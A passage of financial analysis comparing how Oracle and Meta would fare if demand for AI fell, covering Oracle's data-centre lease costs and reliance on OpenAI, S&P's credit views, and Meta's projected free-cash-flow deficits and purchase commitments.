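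The larger difference is what would happen to that cash if demand for AI fell. Spread evenly over 15 to 19 years, Oracle's $260 billion of leases would cost about $14 billion to $17 billion a year once they had all begun. In fiscal 2025, before most of the AI expansion, the whole company generated about $21 billion of operating cash. If OpenAI stopped paying and Oracle could not find other tenants, the rent would use up between two-thirds and five-sixths of that. This would leave $3 billion to $7 billion for dividends, which cost $5.8 billion in fiscal 2026, and for interest on everything Oracle has borrowed since fiscal 2025. About $10 billion of its debt also falls due in fiscal 2028.

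This case is deliberately harsh, because Oracle would probably find some tenants at lower prices. It could also cut its spending on chips quickly, since its purchase commitments are only $13 billion, mostly for power, which is far less than it plans to spend on equipment. Oracle would have more trouble with the buildings. S&P expects it to fare worse than its rivals in a downturn because it depends more on outside customers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have their own work to run on spare machines, as The Decoder's *S&P Global sees OpenAI as a "key credit risk" for Oracle* explains.

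Meta has no comparable customer whose failure could leave it with empty data centres. If its AI products disappointed, people would presumably keep using Facebook and Instagram, and advertisers would keep paying to reach them. But Meta has few outside contracts to help pay for the capacity. S&P thinks Meta's ability to make money from its AI investments is "more limited than that of its peers", which can rent computing power to AI developers and other businesses.

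Meta disagrees, telling Estrada that AI is already increasing engagement and producing better returns for advertisers. Its advertising revenue grew by 27% over the year to the second quarter, but its costs grew by 55% and its operating margin fell from 43% to 31%.

Meta's free cash flow turned negative in the third quarter, at −$2.12 billion, according to EconoTimes' *S&P Keeps Meta’s AA- Rating but Turns Outlook Negative* (2026). Rijo reports that S&P expects a deficit of $22 billion for 2026, rising to $71 billion in 2027 before narrowing to $39 billion in 2028. The 2026 forecast may be too pessimistic or use a stricter definition of free cash flow. By Meta's measure, free cash flow was about $11 billion for the first nine months of 2026, so Meta would need a $33 billion deficit in the last quarter to match S&P's forecast.

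The three deficits total $132 billion, about $42 billion more than Meta's cash and securities in June. Meta could easily borrow the difference at its present rating. Cancelling orders to reduce the deficits would be harder, because Meta's non-cancellable purchase commitments had reached $454.5 billion by September. Unlike Oracle, Meta has firm commitments for equipment as well as buildings, but it has a much stronger business to pay for them. If S&P lowered Meta's rating by one notch, it would still be five notches above Oracle's.
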